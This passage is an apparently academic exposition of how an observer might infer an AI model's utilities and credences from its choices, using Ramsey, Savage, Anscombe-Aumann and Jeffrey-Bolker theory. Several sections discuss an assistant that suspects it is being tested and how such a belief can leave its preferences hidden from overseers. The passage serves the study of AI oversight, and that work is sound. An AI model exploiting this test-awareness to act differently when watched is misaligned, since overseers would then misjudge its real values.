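Suppose reports differ in how many sources they cover, and let the event be that a certain archive is online. The observer first offers the assistant a choice between these options:

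- 40 sources if the archive is online, and 20 if it is offline;
- x sources if the archive is online, and 10 if it is offline.

The observer varies x until the assistant is indifferent, which happens, say, at 60. Let π be the weight the assistant gives to the archive being online. Indifference means that the gain in one case balances the loss in the other:

π × [u(60) − u(40)] = (1 − π) × [u(20) − u(10)].

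Next the observer replaces the 40 in the first option with 60 and again looks for the x that produces indifference. If it is 90, then

π × [u(90) − u(60)] = (1 − π) × [u(20) − u(10)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so u(90) − u(60) = u(60) − u(40). This equation doesn't contain the weight π, so the observer doesn't need to know it. If the next answer is 135, the utilities of 40, 60, 90 and 135 sources are equally spaced, so the utility of a report with 90 sources is two thirds of the way from that of one with 40 to that of one with 135.

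In rank-dependent theory, an event's weight depends on whether the event leads to an option's better or worse outcome, so the example keeps every number for the online case above every number for the offline case.

The method also lets the observer measure the weights. If it assigns B a utility of 0.6 and the matching gamble has an 80% chance of A, then w(0.8) is 0.6. If it instead assigns B a utility of 0.8, the observer has some evidence that the weight equals the stated chance.

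The method still assumes that the agent adds up weighted utilities, and that sources are worth as much to it when the archive is online as when it is offline. The observer also uses each answer to set the next question, so an early mistake shifts every later step. Finally, the method requires a finely graded series of outcomes, because with only A, B and C the observer would have nothing to adjust.

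### Doubts about delivery

Now suppose the assistant has ordinary expected-utility preferences, with utilities of 10 for a full report, 4 for a partial one and 0 for none. It accepts the stated odds of every draw. But it has learned from earlier jobs that the system for sending reports to users loses half of all full reports, leaving the user with nothing, and never loses a partial one. A gamble with a chance p of drawing A is then worth p × 0.5 × 10 = 5p to the assistant. Getting B for sure is worth 4, so the assistant is indifferent between the two at p = 0.8.

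The observer again concludes that u(B) is 0.8 on the scale from C to A. The correct figure is 4/10 = 0.4.

This time no test of the axioms can reveal the error. The assistant values any lottery over A, B and C at 5 times the chance of A plus 4 times the chance of B. This is an expected utility with utilities of 5, 4 and 0, so the assistant satisfies every axiom by the converse half of the theorem. The lottery that exposed the rank-dependent assistant doesn't reveal the error either, because this assistant values both an even chance of A or B and a 90% chance of A at 4.5.

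Doubt doesn't mislead the observer if it applies to all outcomes equally. If the system lost half of all reports of either kind, A would be worth 5, B would be worth 2, and their ratio would still be 0.4. More generally, suppose the agent expects each promised outcome x to arrive with the same probability d, and the same substitute to arrive otherwise. It then values the promise of x at d × u(x) plus a constant. This is a positive affine transformation of u, so the observer recovers the right function. The error arises when the agent trusts some promises more than others. In the example, the matching chance is 0.4 divided by the share of full reports that the assistant expects to arrive. If it expects 80% to arrive, the matching chance is 50%. If it expects fewer than 40% to arrive, it would choose B over a promise of A for certain, and the observer would get even the ranking wrong.

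Unequal trust can also hide how bad an outcome is. An assistant that was indifferent between no report for sure and a 90% chance of A with a 10% chance of losing the user's data (D) seemed to assign D a utility of −9. Suppose it fully trusts the promise of A but thinks the loss would really happen only half the time, perhaps because it suspects a test, and expects no report otherwise. Then

0 = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 × u(D), so u(D) = −18.

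The assistant minds losing the data twice as much as the overseer thinks.

One could reply that 0.8 was the right answer. An outcome is supposed to describe everything the agent cares about, and the lottery offers this assistant only the promise of a full report through an unreliable system. If the promise of A has a utility of 1, the promise of B has a utility of 0.8.

This is true, and it explains why the observer's predictions succeed as long as the system stays the same. But suppose an engineer repairs the system and the assistant knows it. Offered B or a 50% chance of A, the assistant now takes the gamble, because 0.5 × 10 is more than 4. The observer, relying on the figure of 0.8, wrongly predicts that it will take B. Overseers want to know an agent's utilities partly because they expect them to stay the same while the agent's beliefs change with the evidence, but a number that mixes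 utilities with beliefs can become outdated when the agent learns something new.

To address this, the observer also needs evidence about what the assistant believes about delivery. The observer could guarantee delivery in a way the assistant can check, and see whether the matching chance falls from 80% towards 40%. Switching to the trade-off method would not be enough, because its options are also promises. If the assistant expected longer reports to go missing more often, the method would measure the utilities of promised reports rather than of the reports themselves.

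### Caring about the chances themselves

An agent could believe the stated odds, fully trust that the outcomes will be delivered, and still care about chances as more than a means to outcomes. Stefánsson and Bradley give two examples. Ann, a mountaineer, does not want to die but finds a climb worthwhile only if it carries some risk of death, within limits. Bob does not want his father's spare watch but is outraged when his father plans to give it to Bob's sibling. He is satisfied when his father tosses a coin for it instead.

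Both violate the condition that Stefánsson and Bradley call Chance Neutrality, which says that once an agent knows which outcome has occurred, the chance that outcome had should not matter to the agent. Bob much prefers losing the toss to never having had a chance, though he ends up without the watch either way.

Chance Neutrality turns out to be one of two ingredients of expected utility with known chances. Stefánsson and Bradley work in the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, where the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by the agent's credence in each given that it is true. Write V for value, P for credence and G for the proposition that A has a chance of 0.8 and C a chance of 0.2. Then

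V(G) = V(G and A) × P(A given G) + V(G and C) × P(C given G).

Chance Neutrality implies that V(G and A) = V(A) and V(G and C) = V(C). The Principal Principle implies that P(A given G) = 0.8 and P(C given G) = 0.2. Substituting these gives V(G) = 0.8 × V(A) + 0.2 × V(C), and the same steps work for any number of outcomes. Stefánsson and Bradley call the result Linearity, their version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

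The formula also lets us distinguish two of our difficulties. The assistant that doubted delivery had a credence of 0.4 in getting A given G, which was wrong for the observer's purposes. Ann and Bob have the right credences, but V(G and A) differs from V(A) for them.

Chance Neutrality needs careful wording, because a chance can be evidence about something else. For someone who has caught a disease, learning that the chance of catching it was tiny may be bad news, because it could be a sign of a weak immune system or the lack of a treatment. Stefánsson and Bradley therefore also state the condition for complete descriptions of what happens, so that the chance can't be evidence of anything further, and prove a matching version of the result.

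They go on to argue that rationality does not require Chance Neutrality. Rationality does require the Principal Principle, which together with Chance Neutrality entails Linearity. So if Linearity is not a requirement, Chance Neutrality can't be one either. Their case against Linearity rests on a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin (2000). Suppose that at any level of wealth a person turns down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, and never values an extra dollar more as she gets richer. Under Linearity, the only possible reason for her refusal is that extra dollars quickly lose value to her. The 11th dollar above her present wealth must be worth at most 10/11 as much as the 10th-last dollar she already has. This drop repeats every 21 dollars, so the 200th extra dollar is worth at most (10/11)^10, or about 39%, as much. The values of all further dollars then have a finite sum, so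 she must also refuse an even chance of losing $145 or gaining an infinite amount.

Stefánsson and Bradley find the small refusal reasonable and the large one absurd. A defender of Linearity can answer that hardly anyone turns down the small bet at every level of wealth, since a rich person would probably take it. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that we can imagine someone who does turn it down, and that such a person need not be irrational. Their other example makes a weaker assumption, that someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $125 whenever her wealth is below $300,000. At $290,000, she must then refuse to risk $600 for an even chance of $36 billion.

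This argument is about what rationality requires, but the observer needs to know what the assistant does. Still, the argument implies that evidence of the assistant's rationality would not be evidence that the assistant is neutral about chances.

Defenders of Chance Neutrality can try to explain the examples by other goods. Perhaps Ann wants excitement and the respect of fellow climbers, and Bob wants fair treatment. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that Ann would think less of an equally exciting simulated climb, and that having a chance at the watch is part of fair treatment. *Risk*, a textbook chapter on attitudes to risk, has a case that is harder to explain this way. A dying person chooses between gambles whose proceeds will go secretly to their children. Nobody will feel regret or frustration about the draw, but the person may still prefer the more predictable option.

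The other defence is to include the chance in the description of the outcome. Bob can then assign different utilities to "no watch after a fair toss" and "no watch by decree", because they are different outcomes. Stefánsson and Bradley object that this keeps Chance Neutrality only in form, since the chance still accounts for the difference in utility, and that unrestricted redescription would reconcile any choice with any principle. *Risk* is more sympathetic to the move, and regards the dispute as partly about how to describe the same preferences. If utilities are meant to reflect everything an agent wants, and the agent wants to avoid gambling, then the outcomes should include whether it gambled.

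But the same chapter shows that if we redescribe outcomes to keep the idea that the agent maximises expected utility, we can no longer use von Neumann's method to find out what the utilities are. A mother would rather toss a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat than simply give it to either of them. Let a be the outcome that she gives it to Abbie directly, with no chance process, and b the outcome that she gives it to Ben directly. To measure her utilities, we would have to ask how she ranks lotteries between a and b. No such lottery can exist, because both outcomes exclude a chance process. Likewise, "C after an 80% chance of A" cannot be the sure result of an option, or come about with a chance of 50%. The theorem needs preferences over every mixture of the outcomes, and many of those mixtures are now contradictory.

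Stefánsson and Bradley avoid the problem by letting the agent have attitudes to chances themselves and giving up Chance Neutrality. Jeffrey's theory can accommodate this because its preferences are over propositions and it doesn't need lotteries, though it fixes utilities less tightly.

Some forms of concern with chances mislead the observer more than others. Suppose the assistant assigns utilities of 1 to A, 0.6 to B and 0 to C, but subtracts 0.2 from any option with an uncertain result. It is indifferent between B and an 80% chance of A, since 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This assistant violates independence, because it is no longer indifferent if we mix each option evenly with C. The mixture with B is worth 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the mixture with A is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

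Other agents can care about chances without violating any axiom. Stefánsson and Bradley point out that Independence does not imply Chance Neutrality. Suppose a full report (A) is worth 9, a partial one (B) 8 and none 0. Suppose the assistant also values having given the user a chance at a full report, by an amount equal to that chance, however the draw turns out. A lottery is then worth 9 + 1 = 10 times its chance of A plus 8 times its chance of B. All the axioms hold, and B is worth the same as an 80% chance of A. The 80% is correct if we compare B with a full report that was certain to arrive, which is worth 10 in total. But if we count only how much the assistant wants the reports themselves, B is worth 8/9 as much as A.

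Five quite different assistants therefore agree that B is as good as an 80% chance of A:

| Assistant | Utility of B itself (A = 1, C = 0) | Chance of A that matches B | Chance of A that matches an even lottery over A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected utility and trusts delivery | 0.8 | 80% | 90% |
| Uses rank-dependent weights | 0.6 | 80% | 85% |
| Expects half of full reports to go missing | 0.4 | 80% | 90% |
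| Subtracts 0.2 for any uncertainty | 0.6 | 80% | 80% |
| Values the chance of a full report | 0.89 | 80% | 90% |

The last column shows which two violate independence. To distinguish the other three, the observer needs evidence other than choices between these lotteries, such as how the assistant responds to a guarantee of delivery.

Stefánsson and Bradley note that their account and rank-dependent theory, two of the rival explanations, may predict much the same choices. Their account attributes the choices to a desire about chances, while rank-dependent theory attributes them to an attitude to risk that is separate from the agent's desires.

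### Probabilities that the theorem presupposes

Krantz and colleagues' objection would hold even if the stated chances were always the right weights. Someone may hope to derive both beliefs and desires from choices, but von Neumann and Morgenstern derive only the desires and assume the probabilities that represent beliefs. Other theorists, beginning with Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, set out to derive the probabilities from preferences as well.

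The observer of an AI agent wants only to measure the agent's utilities, and already knows the stated chances, having written them into the prompt. Using a known quantity to measure an unknown one is not circular. Deriving probabilities from preferences also would not show that preferences are more basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can often derive probabilities and utilities from preferences and also derive preferences from probabilities and utilities, so these proofs do not establish which depends on which.

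Fishburn also thought that theorists could at least partly avoid the complaint by treating the random device as one more uncertain part of the world. Each state would then specify both what the agent is uncertain about and the device's outcome. One state might be "the server is online and the draw is ticket 3". The agent's preferences between bets on these states would show how likely it thinks each ticket is to be drawn.

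John Pratt, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer built a theory along these lines in the 1960s. Their device picks a point at random in a square. One axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between winning a prize if the point falls in one region and winning it if the point falls in another region of the same area. The indifference must hold even when the prize also depends on some other event, so that the agent regards the device as independent of that event. When the prize depends on the device alone, the agent must also prefer the larger of two regions. The theory still assumes the device's probabilities, but as an assumption about the agent's preferences, which an observer can test.

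With five tickets, the observer can offer the assistant A on one ticket and C on the rest, and check whether it cares which ticket yields A. If it never does, and its credences are coherent, it thinks each ticket has a 20% chance, so the observer no longer has to take the stated 80% on trust. Repeating the test with prizes that also require the server to be online would show whether the assistant thinks the draw and the server are connected.

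The test shows only what the assistant believes about the draw, and the observer needs to know more than that. A rank-dependent assistant also doesn't care which ticket wins, and prefers more winning tickets to fewer. It fails only a later requirement of the theory, that replacing part of a lottery with something equally good must leave the whole lottery equally good. The assistant that expects half of all full reports to go missing meets even that requirement, because its doubts have nothing to do with the tickets.

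## Theorems that derive the probabilities from the agent's choices

If an observer could infer the assistant's credences from its choices, the argument would not need to assume that the assistant weighs outcomes by their stated chances. Several theorists have derived credences and utilities together from an agent's preferences. Each needed another assumption in place of the stated chances, and how narrowly the preferences fix the agent's utilities depends on that assumption.

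### Ramsey's coin

The first such theory comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" (1926). Gaifman and Liu explain in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (2017) that Ramsey started from the idea that a person's decisions depend on how likely they think various facts are and how much they would gain from the possible results. It should then be possible to work out both from the decisions. This is difficult because a single choice reflects both. For example, an assistant that turns down a bet that the archive is online may doubt that it is, or may not much want the prize.

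Ramsey separated the two with an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth makes no difference to the agent apart from any prize that depends on it. Suppose the assistant doesn't care how a certain coin lands. The observer offers it two bets:

- a full report (A) on heads and no report (C) on tails;
- no report on heads and a full report on tails.

If the agent were more confident of heads than tails, it would prefer the bet on heads. If it is indifferent between the two bets, its credence in heads is one half, even if it was never told that the coin is fair.

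The observer can then use the coin to measure utilities. They set the utility of C to 0 and that of A to 1. Assuming reports can cover any number of sources, they look for a report, M, that the assistant finds exactly as good as the first bet. M has a utility of 0.5. A report as good as a coin toss between A and M has a utility of 0.75, one as good as a toss between A and that report has 0.875, and so on. The observer can find the utility of the partial report (B) as precisely as they like by comparing it with these reports.

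Once the observer has the utilities, other credences follow. Suppose the assistant is indifferent between the report with utility 0.75 for sure and a bet that gives A if the archive is online and C if it isn't. Its credence that the archive is online is then 0.75. In general, if an agent is indifferent between x for sure and a bet that gives y if q is true and z if q is false, its credence in q is

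[u(x) − u(z)] / [u(y) − u(z)].

As with the trade-off method, the observer can then also measure the weight of a stated chance.

An agent can be indifferent to swapping the prizes without giving each side of the coin a weight of one half. The rank-dependent assistant gives the better prize in an even lottery a weight of about 0.204, and it passes the swap test because this weight doesn't depend on which side carries the better prize. But its scale is inconsistent. M should be as good as a coin toss between the report a quarter of the way up the scale and the one three quarters of the way up. This assistant assigns M a true utility of 0.204 and the other two about 0.042 and 0.367, so the toss between them is worth only about 0.108. Ramsey's further axioms, which concern equal differences in value, exclude such an agent. For agents that satisfy them, utilities are unique up to a positive affine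 transformation and credences are unique, provided that the coin is ethically neutral.

### Savage's acts and states

Savage's 1954 theory does not require a special coin. It has states of the world, exactly one of which is true, and consequences, which correspond to outcomes in this example. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. Searching the archive is an act that yields A if the archive is online and C if it is offline, while using saved copies yields B either way. The agent has preferences between acts.

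Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, set out the axioms. Besides completeness and transitivity, three of them matter most here:

- The sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequences in some states, those consequences make no difference to which act the agent prefers.
- Monotonicity. If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers to replace B with A in any event that it doesn't treat as impossible.
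- Independence of beliefs from tastes. If the agent would rather bet on one event than another for one prize, it would do so for any other prize.

The last axiom lets the observer define "more likely" by the assistant's choices. If the assistant would rather receive A if the archive is online and C otherwise than A if the user is a student and C otherwise, it thinks the archive being online is more likely. To turn this ranking into numbers, the observer needs a scale, such as 1,000 events that the assistant regards as equally likely and exactly one of which must happen. If the assistant would rather bet on the archive being online than on any 700 of these events together, but would rather bet on any 701 of them together than on the archive, its credence that the archive is online lies between 0.700 and 0.701.

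Savage's proof requires events that can be divided indefinitely. Abdellaoui and Wakker prove the theorem under weaker conditions, which can hold even for a draw from five equally likely tickets if there are only two prizes. Both proofs give unique credences and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. Savage used the derived credences to construct von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries and obtained the utilities from those, whereas Abdellaoui and Wakker derive the utilities directly.

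This theory can also represent the assistant's doubts about delivery, since "the system loses this report" can be one of the states. However, to measure those doubts, the observer has to think of that state and offer bets on it.

Savage also assumed, without listing it among his axioms, that for every consequence there is a constant act, which produces that consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu object that many constant acts are impossible. Suppose someone chooses a plane over a train, but the flight may be cancelled. The consequence "arrived by plane" is possible if the flight leaves, but no act can produce it if the flight is cancelled. Savage's agent must still compare the impossible constant act of arriving by plane in every state with ordinary acts.

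Gaifman and Liu show that two constant acts that the agent does not rank equally are enough, if each act has finitely many possible consequences. The theory then assigns a utility to every consequence that some act yields in an event the agent doesn't treat as impossible. This removes most of the impossible acts, but Gaifman and Liu still assume, as Savage does, that a consequence has the same utility in every state where it occurs.

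### State-dependent utility

Without that assumption, the observer can no longer separate credence from utility. Suppose the assistant's choices fit a credence of 0.5 that the archive is online, with utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 for A, B and C in both states. They fit a credence of 0.8 equally well if we multiply all the utilities in the online state by 0.625 and those in the offline state by 2.5:

| | Online, first version | Offline, first version | Online, second version | Offline, second version |
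|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Utility of a full report | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Utility of a partial report | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Utility of no report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One act yields a partial report if the archive is online and a full one if it is offline. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 in the first version and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.9 in the second. Every other act also keeps its expected utility, because each multiplier cancels the change in credence (0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5). Since no preference changes, both versions satisfy all of Savage's axioms. The same method works for any credences above zero that add to 1.

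Savage's uniqueness result holds only among versions in which utilities are the same in every state. Baccelli (2019) argues in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that choices give no reason to think the state-independent version is correct. Monotonicity doesn't provide a reason either, because it only requires the assistant to rank A over B over C in both states, and the second version also does this.

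Both versions still give the same answer about how close a partial report comes to a full one, because in each state the step from C to B is 0.8 of the step from C to A. The choices don't determine how much the reports matter in one state compared with the other, and that can be important to an overseer. Suppose the two states are "this is a test" and "a real user is waiting". An assistant that thinks each equally likely and cares equally about both would make the same choices as one that is 80% confident of being tested but cares four times as much about real users as about tests.

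New evidence doesn't help to distinguish the two versions. Suppose the assistant sees a signal that is twice as likely in the first state as in the second. The first version's credences of 0.5 and 0.5 become 2/3 and 1/3, and the second version's credences of 0.8 and 0.2 become 8/9 and 1/9. A partial report in both states then has an expected utility of 0.8 in the first version and about 0.667 in the second. A full report in the first state only has about 0.667 and 0.556. For every act, including these two, the second version's expected utility is five sixths of the first's, so both versions still rank the acts in the same order.

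In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the problem with currencies. In Baccelli's adaptation, which uses dollars and euros, one euro will be worth one dollar if an event E happens and two dollars if it doesn't. Suppose an agent values every extra dollar equally and is indifferent between $10 if E happens and $10 if E doesn't. An observer who pays in dollars concludes that the agent's credence in E is 1/2. But the agent is also indifferent between 20 euros if E happens and 10 euros if E doesn't, since both prizes would be worth $20. An observer who pays in euros therefore concludes that its credence in E is 1/3. Both observers can apply Savage's theorem correctly to the bets they offer. They disagree because one assumes that a dollar has the same utility whether or not E happens, while the other assumes this of a euro.

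Ramsey's coin has the same problem. An assistant with a credence of 0.8 in heads, and with utilities multiplied by 0.625 on heads and 2.5 on tails, is still indifferent to swapping the prizes between heads and tails. Some of Ramsey's followers count an event as ethically neutral if it passes this swap test, so they would count this coin as neutral. Ramsey's own definition requires the agent to be indifferent between the event happening and not happening. If the agent must be indifferent whatever the prize, the definition excludes this assistant, but the observer can't check this from the assistant's bets, because the assistant doesn't choose how the coin lands. Baccelli concludes that, on either definition, Ramsey's approach assumes that the problem doesn't arise.

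### Replies to the problem

The economist Edi Karni holds that Savage's unique credences rest on a convention. He also holds that treating utility as state-independent selects one of many representations of the same preferences, and that the axioms neither imply this assumption nor give it any consequences for behaviour. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler work within Savage's framework and give axioms for preferences in which utility depends on events. The credences are then not unique, and Karni and Schmeidler select one set for reasons taken from economic theory. That may be convenient for an economist, but an observer who wants to know whether the assistant believes it is being tested needs to know which credences the assistant actually has.

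Describing the outcomes more fully can give each one a single utility, but it also makes some outcomes impossible in some states. If the assistant cares more about a full report when a real user is waiting, the observer can treat "a full report for a real user" and "a full report in a test" as different outcomes. The first can't occur in a test, so no act can produce it in every state. Including chances in the outcomes caused the same problem and made many of the lotteries contradictory. Gaifman and Liu's result reduces the problem, since the observer then needs only two outcomes that are possible in every state and whose utilities do not vary between states. Those two would fix the relative scale of the states, but the observer would still need some reason besides the assistant's choices to think that their utilities are constant.

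In 1983 Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed also using the preferences the agent would have if it held credences that the observer specifies. If both assistants are told to suppose that the two states are equally likely, the first is indifferent about which state yields the full report, while the second wants it in the state where its utility is 2.5. This distinguishes them, but only by using a probability that the observer supplies. Other theorists would let the agent report its beliefs. Baccelli attributes to Robert Nau the view that true probabilities make sense only if the theory takes them as basic and verbal reports reveal them. An observer can easily ask a language model for its credences, but would then have to trust the answer.

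Jacques Drèze's solution uses choices that influence which state occurs. Suppose the assistant can turn the archive on or off and will get the same report either way. In the first version, the assistant is indifferent, whatever the report. In the second, it prefers the archive to be off if it will get a full report (2.5 against 0.625), and is indifferent if it will get none. Adding a constant to all the utilities in one state would leave the assistant's earlier choices unchanged, but no constant can make it indifferent in both cases in the second version. So this choice can distinguish the versions, unless the assistant cares about having turned the archive off itself.

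Drèze and Aldo Rustichini claimed in 2004 that credences and state-dependent utilities can be separated only if the agent can influence the states in this way. Baccelli disagrees, and argues that under certain assumptions an observer can identify the beliefs of an agent that has no such influence. He also argues that theories that depart from expected utility are less vulnerable to the problem. That wouldn't help the argument about the assistant, because an agent that departed from expected utility would violate the axioms the argument relies on. Baccelli warns that his results make the problem more complex but no less embarrassing for those who want to infer beliefs from choices alone.

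### Anscombe and Aumann's two kinds of uncertainty

Anscombe and Aumann measure credences against a wheel with given chances. In their theory, an act assigns each state a lottery instead of a single outcome. For example, an act might yield an 80% chance of a full report if the server is online and a partial report for sure if it is offline.

The theory derives the credences by applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to acts, mixing two acts by mixing their lotteries in each state. The value of an act is a sum with one term for each state. A further axiom, monotonicity, requires that an act be at least as good overall as another if it yields at least as good a lottery in every state. Together with the other axioms, this implies that every term uses the same utility function, multiplied by a number specific to the state. Scaled to add up to 1, these multipliers are the agent's credences.

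The assistant whose bet on the server matched a 70% chance on the wheel has a multiplier of 0.7 for the online state and 0.3 for the offline state. Anscombe and Aumann read these multipliers as credences and assume that A has the same utility in both states. But 0.7 × 1 equals 0.5 × 1.4, and 0.3 × 1 equals 0.5 × 0.6, so the assistant could instead think the two states are equally likely and want the report more when the server is online. The utilities within each state are determinate, but only if the assistant uses the wheel's stated chances as its weights. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory needs the same assumption to fix the utility of B.

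### Jeffrey and Bolker's propositions

Richard Jeffrey's theory, which Stefánsson and Bradley used, has no separate states and outcomes, only propositions such as "the archive is online" and "the user gets a full report". The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, treats an option as a proposition that the agent can make true, and calls the value of a proposition its desirability. If X and Y can't both be true, then

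des(X or Y) = [P(X) × des(X) + P(Y) × des(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses the example of a swim to show how desirability depends on beliefs. How much a person wants to swim with friends depends on how likely they think they are to get cramp, and how bad cramp would be depends on how likely it is to make them drown. In Bolker's version of the theory, every proposition divides into more specific ones in this way without end, so no proposition has a desirability that is independent of the agent's beliefs.

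The central axiom is averaging. Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* states it for incompatible propositions: if the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers X to "X or Y", and "X or Y" to Y. This is much weaker than independence, which covers mixtures with any chances, because X and Y keep the probabilities the agent already gives them. The agent therefore never has to consider impossible gambles, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey thought this was the theory's main advantage.

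To compare probabilities, the observer takes two propositions X and Y that the agent finds equally good, and a third, Z, that it finds better, where no two of the three can both be true. Suppose X and Y have desirability 0, Z has desirability 1, and their probabilities are 0.2 for X, 0.3 for Y and 0.2 for Z. "X or Z" then has a desirability of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, while "Y or Z" has 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The agent prefers "X or Z" because Z accounts for more of its probability, so the observer can infer that X is less probable than Y. A second axiom, impartiality, says that if this test shows X and Y to be equally probable with one such third proposition, it does so with every other. Broome finds it unsatisfactory that one can explain this axiom only by assuming expected utility theory, which the axioms are supposed to establish, though he adds that Savage's axiom about beliefs and tastes has the same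 fault.

The theory uses preferences that an agent's choices do not show. Jeffrey notes, for example, that you can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one even though you know you can't affect the weather.

An agent also doesn't have to choose the option with the higher desirability. Broome discusses a prisoner's dilemma between twins who think alike. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. If you are 90% sure that your twin will do whatever you do, acting nice has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nasty has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But whatever your twin does, you gain more by acting nasty, and most people who consider such cases think you should. Broome therefore defends the theory as an account of how good propositions are, whether or not it is also a correct account of what to do. An observer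 can't simply infer desirabilities from the choices of an agent that acts nasty here.

### How far desirabilities can vary

Even someone who knew all of an agent's preferences between propositions could not in general determine its desirabilities up to a positive affine transformation. Put the desirability of the whole, the proposition that is true whatever happens, at 0. According to the uniqueness theorem that Broome presents, we can replace the agent's probabilities P and desirabilities U with

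P′ = P × (1 + cU) and U′ = aU / (1 + cU),

for any positive a and any c that keeps 1 + cU above zero for every proposition. All preferences stay the same.

Suppose two equally probable cells make up the whole and have desirabilities of 1 and −1. With a = 1 and c = 0.2, the better cell gets a probability of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and a desirability of 1/1.2 ≈ 0.833. The worse cell gets a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and a desirability of −1/0.8 = −1.25. The whole still has a desirability of 0, because 0.6 × 0.833 ≈ 0.5 and 0.4 × −1.25 = −0.5.

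This transformation changes the ratios of utility differences that a positive affine transformation preserves. The whole was halfway between the two cells in utility and is now 60% of the way from the worse to the better. With state-dependent utility, the relative distances between A, B and C stayed the same within each state, but here they can change too.

The possible values of c depend on the range of desirabilities. If desirabilities range from −1 to 1, and some propositions reach each limit, then c can be anything strictly between −1 and 1, so the better cell could have any probability strictly between 0 and 1. If they ranged from −10 to 10, c would have to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. If they are unbounded in both directions, c must be 0, so probabilities are unique and desirabilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation.

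Unboundedness in one direction isn't enough for uniqueness. Broome points out that we can always turn such a desirability function into a bounded one that represents the same preferences, so being unbounded above need not mean that anything is extremely desirable. It is also hard to say what an agent with desirabilities unbounded in both directions would prefer. Such an agent has no best or worst proposition, but neither do some other agents. Jeffrey gave a necessary and sufficient condition for unboundedness in both directions, but Broome finds it hard to grasp intuitively. No finite record of an AI agent's choices could establish that its desirabilities are unbounded in both directions.

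Bolker and Jeffrey attributed the weaker uniqueness of their result to the smaller set of preferences they start from. Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage require the agent to rank outcomes attached to arbitrary chances or states, including combinations that could never occur. These extra preferences fix the numbers.

### Should we use this framework for AI agents?

In the AI safety community, Vladimir Nesov similarly observed in 2009 that one can mix probability and utility in different ways and still express the same preferences. Abram Demski, in *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, represents each event by an arrow whose horizontal part is its probability and whose vertical part is its probability times its expected utility. The arrow for "X or Y" is the sum of the arrows for X and Y. The changes that preserve the agent's preferences include rotating all the arrows together, which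 moves part of what we called probability into utility and vice versa.

Demski's example is a traveller who doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds they are in and hasn't decided which path to take. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). Demski rotates the picture by 30 degrees, but the formula above with a = 1 and c = −0.5 gives simpler numbers:

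| | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path in Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Right path in Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Left path in Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right path in Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |

The left path was worth 0.25 and the right path −0.25. With the new numbers, they are worth about 0.29 and −0.22, so the traveller still goes left. But the choice of path was originally no evidence about which world the traveller is in, and now Left World has a probability of 29% if they go left and 67% if they go right.

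One commenter on the post asked how such a correlation between an action and a hidden fact could arise, and suspected that the picture doesn't suit decision-making. Demski agreed that the correlation is peculiar but thought it was a counterintuitive consequence of the axioms. Savage's axioms rule it out, which Demski considers cheating. Another commenter saw only a mathematical trick, and a third preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who justified probabilities by conditions on coherent belief before bringing in utility. On that approach, a traveller who believes that the path and the world are independent has the first set of probabilities. The second set also fits their preferences, but that is no reason to ascribe it to them. This seems right if beliefs have effects besides choices. If a trained agent also makes predictions, for example, they give an observer evidence about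 its credences that doesn't come from its preferences.

Demski later described a different advantage of the framework, that an agent can have an expected value for every event without having an underlying utility function. The agent needs only the preferences it has given its present beliefs, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern require preferences between arbitrary gambles. People can compare events fairly easily but find it nearly impossible to compare complete descriptions of the world. An AI agent might likewise value things in terms of the concepts it uses, such as reports and users, without ranking every possible arrangement of particles. But one can also represent such values without Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, by defining a utility function over the agent's own simplified model of the world. Their theory also leaves open how the agent forms its propositions and how its desirabilities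 should change when it acquires new concepts.

For the assistant, the choice of framework affects the figure of 0.8. Suppose a full report has a desirability of 1, no report −1, a partial report 0.6 and the whole 0. The partial report is then again four fifths of the way from no report to a full one. With c = 0.2, the desirabilities of the three reporting outcomes become 0.833, −1.25 and 0.536, which puts the partial report about 86% of the way up. The assistant is still indifferent between the partial report and the gamble with a stated 80% chance of a full report, because its credence that it will get the full report if it takes the gamble has also risen to about 86%.

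The observer could exclude this version by requiring the credence to equal the stated 80%, as the Principal Principle normally does. Then c would have to be 0, and the partial report would return to four fifths. But the observer would again be relying on an extraneous probability.

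## Agents whose preferences violate the axioms

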